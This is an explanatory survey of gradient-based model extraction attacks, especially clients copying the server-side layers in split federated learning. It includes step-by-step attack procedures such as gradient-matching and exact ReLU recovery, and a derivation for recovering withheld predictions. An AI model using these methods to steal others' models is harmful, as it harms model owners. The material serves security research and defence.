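# Model extraction from gradients, and its limits when the target is still being trained in a federated system

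## What is model extraction from gradients, and who is in a position to do it?

Model extraction is an attack that produces a working copy of a machine-learning model whose weights the attacker cannot read. The model is usually a neural network, a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a table of numbers, called weights, and pass the result through a simple non-linear function. To set the weights, the trainer takes a labelled example and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The trainer uses the gradient to adjust every weight by a small amount that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

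Attackers have mostly targeted finished models behind an online interface. They send inputs, record the predictions and train their own network on the pairs. Some joint training schemes keep part of the network on a server and withhold its predictions, but the server must still send gradients to the participants so that they can train their own part. A participant can try to copy the model from those gradients. The original is called the target model, and the copy is the surrogate model. Direct evidence on how well this works comes mainly from two studies with overlapping authors, both on small image classifiers. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) describes five attacks, four of which use gradients. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger attack for models still in training.

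### What counts as a copy

Someone who only observes a network's behaviour cannot recover its exact weights, because many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights coming into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights going out by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes.

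They define three more realistic goals. Write $f$ for the target and $\hat f$ for the surrogate. Functional equivalence requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. Fidelity only requires agreement on inputs from some distribution of interest, and in practice it is the share of test inputs to which both models give the same label:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right].$$

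Accuracy leaves the target out of the comparison. It is the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right].$$

Accuracy and fidelity can differ whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target labels 92% of test images correctly, a surrogate that labels every image correctly would have 100% accuracy but only 92% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the other 8%. An exact copy of the target would have 92% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

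The measure that matters depends on the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a good model without paying for the data and computing cares about accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues call the other motive reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a stand-in for preparing further attacks, such as images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. These images fool the original model more often if the stand-in shares its errors, so this attacker cares about fidelity. Functional equivalence would serve either purpose, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that achieving it takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width in the worst case. Li, Rakin and colleagues consider it impractical and score their surrogates on accuracy and fidelity.

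*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) keeps the same three goals and cites an experiment in which an attacker with all the training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. A surrogate several points short of 100% may therefore be about as close to the target as training can bring it.

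### Three gradients, and a different attack

The word "gradient" is incomplete until one adds with respect to what. The same loss has a gradient with respect to the weights, another with respect to the input, and another with respect to an activation, meaning the output of an intermediate layer. They carry different information, which is easiest to see in the last layer of a classifier. That layer turns an activation $a$ into class scores $Wa$ and then into probabilities $p$. With the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, and with $y$ as the vector that has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere,

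$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (p-y)\,a^\top, \qquad \nabla_a \mathcal{L} = W^\top (p-y).$$

The gradient with respect to the weights can expose the data because it contains $a$, a trace of the data, while the gradient with respect to the activation can expose the model because it contains $W$. This explanation is only approximate for deeper networks, where the two are more mixed together.

The danger to the data is the better known. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, considered an attacker who knows the network $F$ and its weights $W$ and who receives the weight gradient $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ that another participant computed on a private example. The attacker starts from a random dummy image $x'$ and dummy label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the dummy until the two gradients match:

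$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(F(x';W),\,y') - \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \right\rVert^2.$$

In data reconstruction, an attacker who has the model's weights adjusts a dummy image until its gradient matches the one produced by a private image. On four image datasets, the dummy became a nearly pixel-for-pixel copy of the private image. Model extraction can also work by matching gradients, but there the attacker chooses the data and tries to recover the weights.

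A company that explains its classifier's decisions may reveal gradients with respect to the input. The simplest such explanation is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the output, which is the input gradient itself. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that users can quickly reconstruct a model from an interface that returns these maps. The maps are gradients of the model's output, whereas a training server returns the gradient of a loss, which also depends on the label submitted with the query.

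In split training, the setting of the two studies by Li and colleagues, the participant receives the loss gradient with respect to an activation. It holds all the layers between its input and that activation, so it can use the chain rule to compute the loss gradient with respect to the input as well.

### From federated to split federated learning

Federated learning lets many parties, such as hospitals or phone owners, train one model without pooling their data. In the standard version, the server sends every client the complete current model. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models and sends out the average. Extraction is pointless in this version because, as Li, Rakin and colleagues observe, a free-rider can join and download the latest model.

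*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) proposed split federated learning (SFL), partly to fix this weakness and partly because small devices cannot run a whole deep network. SFL splits the network so that every client holds the first layers (the client-side part) and only the server holds the rest (the server-side part). Split learning, an older scheme, divides the network the same way but makes clients take turns, whereas SFL lets them work in parallel. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still covers SFL among the federated methods for medical imaging.

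Thapa and colleagues also claimed that clients who see only gradients cannot infer the server-side weights. They extended their reasoning from the reverse case, in which a curious server would have to solve for all the client-side weights at once. They considered this highly unlikely to succeed when the client-side layers are large enough. Their argument may be right about the weights, but it does little to rule out an attacker building a surrogate that behaves like the target, which doesn't require the original weights.

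One training step, in the version that Li, Rakin and colleagues attack, goes like this:

1. The client takes a batch of examples $x$ with labels $y$ and runs the examples through its layers $C$, which gives the activation $A = C(x)$.
2. It sends $A$ and $y$ to the server and keeps $x$.
3. The server runs $A$ through its layers $S$ and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}(S(A), y)$.
4. The server works backwards through its layers, updates their weights and returns $\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$ to the client.
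5. The client continues the backward pass through its own layers and updates them.

At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the server averages the clients' versions of the client-side part of the model and sends the average to all of them.

Thapa and colleagues describe two ways to run the server's half of the model. In the first, the server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each client and averages the copies every epoch. In the second, it keeps a single copy, which serves the clients one after another and is updated after each. The 2023 attacks target the second variant, and the 2024 attack targets the first. In the second variant, a client that sends the same activation twice receives gradients computed with different weights, because other clients' updates have been applied in between. The weights differ less if the server is fine-tuning a model that barely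 changes than if it is training one from scratch.

### What the attacker has to work with

In both studies the attacker is a client. It can read the client-side part completely, since it needs those layers to take part at all. It knows the architecture of the server-side part and the loss function, but none of the server-side weights. The number of layers in the server-side part, $N$, largely sets the size of the task. (Li, Chen and colleagues count the client's layers instead, so their cut after layer 6 of an 11-layer network means $N = 5$.)

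A client makes a gradient query when it sends the server an activation and a label and receives the gradient in return. The server never sees the input that produced the activation, so it cannot directly check whether that input was a photograph or noise, or whether the label is true. An attacker can exploit this by sending the activation from one image with each possible label in turn, collecting a different gradient each time. The attacker never receives the model's predicted label or scores. Each query also trains the target model, so an attacker who sends noise or false labels damages the model it is trying to steal.

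Assuming that the client knows the server-side architecture is generous, because none of the five steps above requires the server to disclose it. But a client that can read the first six layers of a standard design may well guess the rest.

The attacker's data vary more. Li, Rakin and colleagues consider three cases:

- Random noise, for a free-rider or for someone with no similar data. They cite earlier work in which noise served an attacker better than a drastically different dataset.
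- Auxiliary data, which resemble the training data but carry different labels. For a target trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they use the hundred-class CIFAR-100.
- A limited share of the training data itself. In their fine-tuning experiments this is 1,000 images, against a full training set of 50,000.

Li, Chen and colleagues consider only two extremes, in which the attacker has either no training data or less than 2% of it. Real participants ordinarily have some training data, since clients join because they have data to contribute. In a ten-client system with evenly divided data, each client would hold a tenth of the total.

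### Why the server withholds predictions

The server can withhold predictions from the client without affecting training. The client has already sent the labels, so the server can compute the loss itself, and the client needs only the gradient to update its layers.

The server also has good reason to withhold predictions. Li, Rakin and colleagues tried three published attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, assuming the server answered prediction queries. Two of them, CopyCat CNN and Knockoff-random, send in images from another source (here CIFAR-100) and train the surrogate on the target's answers. Given enough queries, both produced surrogates with what the researchers call very high accuracy, even with a large $N$. The third uses a generator network to create inputs instead of real images, and trains the surrogate to match the target's confidence scores on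 them. With 2 million queries it reached high accuracy at $N = 5$. That is about twice what an honest client in their ten-client runs would send over all 200 epochs, so a server that counted queries might notice. The same method copied the server-side part much more easily than a whole network, so the first layers that SFL gives to clients are valuable to an attacker.

In some forms of split training, the server cannot withhold its output. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a U-shaped version in which the client holds the first and last layers, so its labels never leave it. The server then has to send the output of its middle layers to the client, which could train a copy of those layers on pairs of what it sent and what it received. Even where the server can withhold its output, that protection ends after training unless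 the owner extends it. Clients presumably want to use the model they helped train, and an owner who lets them query it for predictions is exposed to the older attacks again.

Surveys of split learning include little coverage of clients that copy the server's layers. Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, while Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, sort them into inference, poisoning and backdoors. Neither scheme has a separate class for this attack.

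### Servers that steal from clients

The server can also try to steal the clients' layers. It needs an attack only if it does not average those layers itself, since a server that does can read them. Thapa and colleagues give the averaging to a second server for that reason. In *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023), the server trains a substitute for the client's layers against its own layers as they change during training, using a small dataset for the same task and none of the clients' activations. With a one-layer client part and data amounting to at most 1% of the private training set, the stolen version lost 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Other attacks do learn from the activations. *Model Rake* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defends against those by giving each client two deliberately different sets of first layers, so that a single substitute ends up somewhere between them.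 On one dataset this cut the stolen model's accuracy from 78.99% to 36.87% and left the real model's almost unchanged (80.41% against 80.34%). The tests used tabular data, with each client holding different columns of the same records, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers in SFL.

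## How much does a gradient reveal about a model that does not change?

Most exact results for a target whose weights stay fixed between queries concern gradients with respect to the model's input. They apply to split training because the server-side part is itself a network that takes the activation as input.

The simplest target is a linear model $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle$, which multiplies each of its $d$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is the weight vector $w$, whatever $x$ is, so a single gradient query gives the attacker the whole model. An attacker who sees only the output gets one number per query and needs $d$ queries, which is 784 for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

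The gradient of a network with several layers depends on the input. The most common non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A network built from it is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece.

### Recovering a two-layer network exactly

Milli and colleagues used this structure to recover a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and one output:

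$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(\langle A_i, x\rangle, 0).$$

The vector $A_i$ holds the weights going into hidden unit $i$, and the number $w_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output. The unit is active where $\langle A_i, x\rangle$ is positive and contributes nothing elsewhere. The boundaries between active and inactive cut the input space into regions, and within a region the gradient is a sum over the active units:

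$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i A_i.$$

When the input crosses the boundary of unit $i$, this sum gains or loses one term, so the gradient changes by $w_i A_i$ or $-w_i A_i$.

Suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden units has $w_1 = 2$, $A_1 = (1,0)$, $w_2 = -1$ and $A_2 = (1,1)$. At the point $(1,1)$ both units are active, and the gradient is $2(1,0) - (1,1) = (1,-1)$. At $(1,-2)$ only the first unit is active, and the gradient is $(2,0)$. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives $(-1,-1)$, which is $w_2 A_2$, so the attacker has isolated the second unit's contribution without seeing any weights.

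The algorithm does this for every hidden unit:

1. It picks a random line through the input space. With probability one, the line crosses every unit's boundary exactly once.
2. It queries the gradient at both ends and at the middle of a long segment of the line. If the gradients at the ends of the left half differ, it keeps that half, and otherwise it keeps the right half. It repeats the halving until the segment is so short that it very probably contains a single boundary, and subtracts the gradients at the two ends.
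3. It carries on along the line from there until it has found all $h$ boundaries.
4. It now has each $w_i A_i$ up to its sign, because it doesn't know on which side of the boundary the unit is active. It queries the network's output at $2h$ points and solves a set of linear equations for the signs.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this yields a function identical to $f$ after at most a constant times $h \log (h/\delta)$ queries. The algorithm reports when it fails. The proof assumes that the vectors $A_i$ have length one, that no two of them are collinear, and that they are linearly independent. One can rewrite the network to satisfy the first two assumptions (in the example, by dividing $A_2$ and multiplying $w_2$ by $\sqrt 2$). The third means that the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs, because a space of $d$ dimensions contains at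 most $d$ linearly independent vectors. The network also has no biases, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU.

The number of gradient queries does not depend on $d$. An attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of $dh$ queries (often called label queries in the literature), because the network has $dh + h$ weights and each query here returns a single real number. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and 100 hidden units, that is about 307,000 output queries, compared with about 100 gradient queries, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

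The algorithm finds boundaries by testing whether two gradients are exactly equal, so a little noise, or a small change in the weights between two queries, would look like a boundary.

### Do the signs require predictions?

Li, Rakin and colleagues give this algorithm as their reason for turning to approximate attacks. They say gradients alone can extract at most one layer, because finding the signs in a two-layer network takes prediction queries, which a server in split federated learning can refuse. They describe the published procedure correctly, since steps 1 to 3 use only gradients and step 4 uses outputs, but the gradients already contain the signs.

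In the example, a jump of $(-1,-1)$ would also fit a second unit with $A_2 = (-1,-1)$ and $w_2 = -1$, which points the other way and is active on the opposite side of the boundary. The attacker can rule out this candidate using the gradient on either side of the boundary. At $(1,1)$, for instance, that network's gradient would be $(2,0)$, but the attacker observed $(1,-1)$.

The general argument is elementary calculus. The difference in a continuous network's output between two points is the integral of its gradient along a path between them. Gradients known everywhere therefore fix the network up to one added constant, and in a network without biases the constant is zero, since $f(0) = 0$. For the two-layer network there is even a shortcut. Within a region, each active unit adds $w_i \langle A_i, x\rangle$ to the output, so

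$$f(x) = \langle \nabla f(x), x \rangle.$$

The attacker can replace each output query in step 4 with a gradient query at the same point and run the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For instance, the gradient $(2,0)$ at $(1,-2)$ gives an output of 2, which is what the network computes there. The substitution is derived here; Milli and colleagues did not need it because they assumed the outputs were available.

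If the model has biases, the shortcut fails and the attacker cannot determine a constant. In a classifier, which computes one score for each class, a wrong constant in one score would shift predictions towards or away from that class. The gradient that a training server returns also lets the attacker determine this constant.

### What the loss adds

The formula given earlier for the last layer of a classifier, $\nabla_a \mathcal{L} = W^\top (p-y)$, extends to a server-side part of any depth. One replaces $W$ with the Jacobian $J$ of the class scores $z$, a table whose row for each class is the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input. If there are $K$ classes, and the usual softmax function turns $z$ into the probabilities $p$, a client that submits label $k$ receives

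$$g_k = J^\top (p - e_k),$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. This formula is standard. What follows from it for extraction is a derivation made here, and neither Milli and colleagues nor Li, Rakin and colleagues report it.

Suppose the attacker submits the same input with two different labels and subtracts the answers. The probabilities cancel, leaving

$$g_k - g_l = \nabla z_l - \nabla z_k.$$

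The attacker thus obtains the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which Milli and colleagues' algorithm also uses. If the server holds only the last layer, the score gradients are the rows of that layer's weight matrix. Submitting one activation with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels then gives the attacker every difference between rows. The attacker can't tell from these differences whether the same vector has been added to every row, but this doesn't matter, because such a vector changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

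Now take the gradients for all $K$ labels and add them up, weighting each by the model's probability for that label:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, g_k = J^\top \Big(p - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k e_k\Big) = J^\top (p - p) = 0.$$

The attacker knows every $g_k$ but not $p$, so this is a system of linear equations for $p$. If the gradients span $K-1$ dimensions, the maximum, the only solution whose entries add up to 1 is the model's prediction. They span fewer dimensions only when the gradients of the score differences are linearly dependent, as they must be if the activation has fewer than $K-1$ numbers.

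With two classes, the prediction can be calculated from the lengths of the gradients for the two labels. Let $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and suppose that $\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2 = (3,4)$, which has length 5. The gradient for label 1 is $-0.2 \times (3,4) = (-0.6,-0.8)$, which has length 1, and the gradient for label 2 is $0.8 \times (3,4) = (2.4, 3.2)$, which has length 4. These lengths are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8, so the probability of class 1 is the length for label 2 divided by the sum of the two lengths, or $4/5$.

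All of this requires noiseless gradients for every label at the same input and the same weights. An attacker can keep the weights the same even during training, because a client sends whole batches and the server updates its weights only after processing each batch. The attacker can put $K$ copies of one activation into a batch, each with a different label, and get all $K$ gradients from the same weights. The identity fails if the server's layers mix the examples in a batch, as batch normalisation does during training, or switch off units at random, as dropout does. Noise matters most when the model is confident. At $p = (0.999, 0.001)$ one gradient is 999 times as long as the other, so an error of a thousandth of the longer gradient is about as large as the shorter one.

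Under these conditions, a client can compute predictions even if the server refuses prediction queries, as long as it answers gradient queries for any label. Each prediction takes $K$ gradient queries, so the prediction-based attacks that Li, Rakin and colleagues found so effective should be possible against a frozen ten-class model with about ten times as many queries. Neither study of split federated learning ran such an attack, so its accuracy in practice is unknown. The identity also matters for attackers who train a surrogate to reproduce the target's gradients, because a surrogate that matches them for every label at some input must also give the same probabilities at that input.

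### Exact recovery of deeper networks

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to three layers, and whether about $kh$ gradient queries would suffice for a network of $k$ layers with $h$ units each. Later work on exact recovery has largely used a model's outputs rather than its gradients. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Hamidi, 2023) describes two such attacks from 2020. Rolnick and Kording's attack works through the network layer by layer, while Carlini and colleagues' attack needs fewer queries but assumes that the attacker knows the architecture.

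The networks in this literature are small. According to *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024), the best methods until then had reconstructed up to 100,000 parameters in shallow networks, but only about 1,000 in a five-layer ReLU network. VGG-11, by comparison, has millions of parameters. Recent work assumes less prior knowledge of the network, and in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), the attacker knows only the sizes of the input and the output. The attack computes second-order derivatives from the raw outputs and uses them to recover the network layer by layer. Because the equations for each layer are sensitive to errors in the previous one, the attack can use them to check whether it has recovered a layer correctly.

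*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a client in split training, although its proofs concern networks built from polynomials instead of ReLUs. Once the attacker has recovered the first layers, it uses many output queries to estimate the gradient of the remaining network with respect to those layers' output. It then uses this gradient to find the space that the next layer's weights span. A client in split federated learning already holds the first layers, and the server sends it the corresponding gradient of the loss at every step.

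### Training a surrogate on gradients

For classifiers of realistic size, attackers settle for a surrogate that behaves like the target. Milli and colleagues tested how much gradients help with this. They trained one surrogate to match only the target's predictions, and another to match its input gradients as well, by adding the squared difference between the surrogate's and the target's gradients to the loss. The attacker had 10,000 unlabeled images from the same source as the training data and used the same network design as the target.

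| Target | Images | Queries with gradients and predictions | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | MNIST | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network (95% accuracy) | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 (75% accuracy) | CIFAR-10 | about a tenth as many | |

The saving shrinks as the target grows, from a factor of a thousand for the one-layer network to a factor of ten for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Milli and colleagues conclude that the saving depends more on the complexity of the model than on the difficulty of the images, since the same small convolutional network gave a factor of a hundred on both datasets. This trend suggests that a client copying many server-side layers would gain less from each gradient than one copying a few. The attacker saw predictions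 in both conditions, so the experiment does not show how much gradients reveal on their own.

Two follow-up experiments tested weaker attackers. In the first, the attacker sent random noise instead of images, and the advantage of gradients grew. The surrogate of the small MNIST network reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries without them. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding surrogates reached 50% with gradients and 11% without, so gradients helped a great deal but the copy was still poor. In the second experiment, the surrogate had a different architecture from the target. Gradients still cut the number of queries tenfold when a VGG-11 surrogate copied a ResNet-18 target, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG-11. Milli and colleagues suspect that gradients help more when the surrogate is more complex than the target, though they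 could not say which of these two networks is more complex.

### Estimating gradients from predictions

An attacker who sees only predictions can estimate a gradient by nudging the input slightly and recording how much the output moves. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, built an attack without any real data on this principle. Its generator network produces inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $D$ changes with the input, and that depends on the hidden target. The attack estimates it from $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length one and a small step $\epsilon$:

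$$\hat\nabla D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d\,\big(D(x+\epsilon u_i) - D(x)\big)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries. With the default of $m=10$ directions and batches of 128 inputs, one round of the attack uses 1,408 queries to estimate gradients and 640 to train the surrogate. After 30 million queries, the surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.85% accuracy, compared with 92.26% for the target.

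If the target comes with an explanation service that returns its input gradients, the attacker does not have to estimate them. *MEGEX* (2021) describes such an attack, which also trains a generator but takes the gradients from the explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematisation of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, reports that MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries. When reproduced for the comparison, the prediction-only attack that MEGEX was meant to improve on needed 20 million queries for the same accuracy. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

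An eightfold saving is hard to reconcile with a test by Kariyappa and colleagues, who gave their own attack perfect gradients in place of estimates. This raised the surrogate's accuracy by only 3.8% on average when the attack was allowed fewer queries, and the difference was negligible at 30 million queries. Under their default settings, a round would take 768 queries instead of 2,048 if each prediction came with its gradient, a saving of less than a factor of three. The two attacks had different targets and training settings, so neither result refutes the other. But the size of the saving clearly depends on how well the prediction-only attack performs, and the one reproduced for *MEGEX* was weak compared with the 89.85% that Kariyappa and colleagues got from predictions alone, though they used 1.5 times as many queries.

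Nudging every input number separately becomes very expensive for large images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, instead nudge whole patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels, and train the surrogate to match the average gradient in each patch. Their totals work out at about 13 queries per image. With 20,000 real photographs, they copied a classifier of 200 bird species that was 77.1% accurate. Their surrogate reached 61.21% accuracy and agreed with the target on 67.48% of test images, and the best competing attacks managed 56.39% and 58.44%. (Some caution is in order, as many of the figures that they print for another dataset, Caltech-256, repeat the bird figures digit for digit.)

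The patches have to follow the content of the image. When Zhao and colleagues cut 10,000 bird photographs into a plain grid, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 55.47% to 19.09%, even though the grid used twenty times as many queries. They also keep only the gradient values above half the maximum in each image, and found that the attack became much worse without this step. Evidently, an attacker can benefit from a coarse estimate of the gradient, though a careless estimate can weaken the attack.

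### Explanation services today

Explanation services rarely return raw gradients. Many smooth them or combine several into one map that is easier to read. Milli and colleagues found that one such method, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, helped the attacker about as much as raw gradients. Later evidence is more mixed. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up also called *MEGEX*, extended the generator attack to Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. According to Oksuz and colleagues, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both helped the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but were less effective on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the risk depends on how much of the signal needed by the attacker remains after processing.

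Oksuz and colleagues also object to the common use of "black-box" for all these attacks. The term describes what the attacker knows about the weights but not what the service returns, and a service can keep every weight secret while returning gradients that are nearly as useful. To measure what an explanation adds, they recommend comparing the same attacker with and without it, keeping the number of queries and everything else the same. In one of the cleaner comparisons of this kind, training surrogates on explanation maps as well as predictions raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

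Switching off the explanations doesn't remove the risk entirely, since some attackers derive their own from the target's predictions and keep part of the advantage. LIME and SHAP, two other popular explanation methods, score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. These scores helped attackers copy simple models of tabular data, in one case with 100 queries, but the pixel-by-pixel scores for images were not informative enough to copy an image classifier.

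The systematisation excludes gradients that a server sends during distributed training, because these are not explanations. Most of its attackers see predictions as well as explanations, whereas a client in split federated learning does not see predictions.

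## How does an attacker match gradients using auxiliary data?

A client that never sees the target's predictions can still train a surrogate to produce the same gradients as the target. Li, Rakin and colleagues call this attack gradient-matching model extraction (GM-ME). Its loss is similar to the one Milli and colleagues used on explanation services, but theirs also compared the two models' predictions.

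The attacker needs auxiliary images, which resemble the target's training data, and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs each auxiliary image $x_i$ through the client-side part, which gives an activation $A_i$.
2. It sends $A_i$ to the server several times, each time with a different label $k$, and stores the gradients $g_{i,k}$ that come back.
3. It builds a surrogate $\hat S_\theta$ with the same architecture as the server-side part and random weights $\theta$.
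4. It feeds the stored activations and labels to the surrogate, computes the gradients that the surrogate would have returned, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring them closer to the stored ones.
5. It attaches the trained surrogate to the client-side part, which it already has, and so obtains a complete model.

The server takes part only in step 2. The attacker can do the rest on its own computer, as often as it likes.

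In symbols, the attacker looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \left\lVert \nabla_{A_i}\mathcal L\big(\hat S_\theta(A_i),\,k\big) - g_{i,k}\right\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient inside the bars is the surrogate's. The attacker computes it with the server's loss function $\mathcal L$ and the same label $k$ it sent to the server, so it doesn't need to guess labels. The expression sums the squared differences over every number in the activation, every label and every image.

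Gradient matching does not use the image's true class. An attacker can send a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a lamp labeled "cat" and then send it again labeled "truck", although CIFAR-10 has no class for lamps. The gradients returned for both labels depend on the hidden weights.

A model with a single weight shows why the attacker uses several labels. Suppose the server multiplies a one-number activation $a$ by a weight $w$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(wa-y)^2$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is then $w(wa-y)$. Let the true weight be 2, and let the attacker send $a=1$. With the label $y=1$, the server returns a gradient of 2, which fits a weight of 2 or $-1$. With $y=0$, it returns 4, which fits a weight of 2 or $-2$, so only $w=2$ fits both gradients.

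The gradient for a single label can also reveal very little about a classifier. If the target assigns an image a probability close to 1 of being a cat, the gradient for the label "cat" is close to zero, and the attacker learns much more by submitting the image with a different label. As derived earlier, the gradients for all the labels together usually determine the predicted probabilities as well.

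### The cost of a second derivative

The quantity that GM-ME minimises already contains a derivative, taken with respect to the activation, and the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Write $\hat g$ for the surrogate's gradient on one query and $r = \hat g - g$ for its error. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \lVert r\rVert^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial \hat g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} r, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat g}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal L}{\partial A\,\partial \theta}.$$

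*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of mixed derivative for an attack on language models in which the attacker adjusts labels instead of weights.

The table $\partial \hat g/\partial\theta$ has a row for each number in the activation and a column for each weight, so it would be enormous for a network like VGG-11. The attacker can compute the product of this table and $r$ without building the table, by treating $r$ as a constant, computing the single number $\langle \hat g, r\rangle$, and differentiating that number with respect to $\theta$. This takes one backward pass through the surrogate to get $\hat g$, and a second through all the calculations so far, including those of the first backward pass.

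*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that training on derivatives takes one forward and two backward passes per step, compared with one of each in ordinary training, and is often numerically unstable. Li, Rakin and colleagues measured a much larger gap. With eight layers on the server ($N=8$), training the surrogate took 5,523 seconds, against 313 seconds for ordinary training. An extra backward pass can't explain an eighteenfold difference, even if it takes longer than the first. The rest presumably comes from using more examples and training steps, since pairing the same image with each label creates a separate example. Even so, a training time of about an hour and a half is unlikely to deter an attacker.

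### How well the attack copies a fixed model

These results are for targets whose weights barely change while the attacker collects gradients. Li, Chen and colleagues later found that GM-ME and the other 2023 attacks suit frozen models but work poorly on models still being trained.

In the main experiment, the target was a VGG-11 with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacker made 100,000 gradient queries. An honest client in a ten-client system would send that many examples in twenty epochs.

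With two layers on the server, the surrogate reached 92.02% accuracy and 99.87% fidelity, so it disagreed with the target on 13 of the 10,000 test images. Taken literally, these figures also mean that the surrogate was right and the target wrong on all 13, so they may not come from a single run. The surrogate's accuracy fell to 80.28% with $N=5$ and 12.45% with $N=8$, compared with 10% for guessing.

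The near-perfect copy at $N=2$ is not very surprising. The standard VGG-11 has eight convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, so the server holds a two-layer fully connected network much like those that Milli and colleagues could recover exactly. At $N=5$, the attacker must also copy two convolutional layers.

CIFAR-100 was harder. The surrogate's accuracy was 68.76% at $N=2$ but only 1.28% at $N=5$, close to the 1% expected from guessing. This may be partly because the queries have to cover more labels. An attacker with 100,000 queries can send 10,000 images under each of ten labels, but only 1,000 under each of a hundred.

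The number of layers matters less for some architectures. When the target was MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, the surrogate still reached 91.86% at $N=5$, more than eleven points above the VGG-11 surrogate. MobileNetV2 has fewer weights than VGG-11 and has shortcuts that carry an activation unchanged past some layers. Either feature might make it easier to copy, but comparing two architectures can't separate their effects. A value of $N$ that protects one architecture may therefore not protect another.

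### How similar the images have to be

The attack on a CIFAR-10 target worked with CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data, less well with SVHN (house numbers), and badly with MNIST (handwritten digits).

One likely reason is that an inactive ReLU unit adds nothing to the gradient. If a unit is inactive for every auxiliary image, the stored gradients contain no information about its incoming weights, and more queries with similar images won't help. Grey digits on a black background probably leave many units inactive that photographs of animals and vehicles would activate. The surrogate would then keep roughly random weights for units that matter to the target's real task. This would explain the order of the three datasets, although their accuracies alone don't confirm it.

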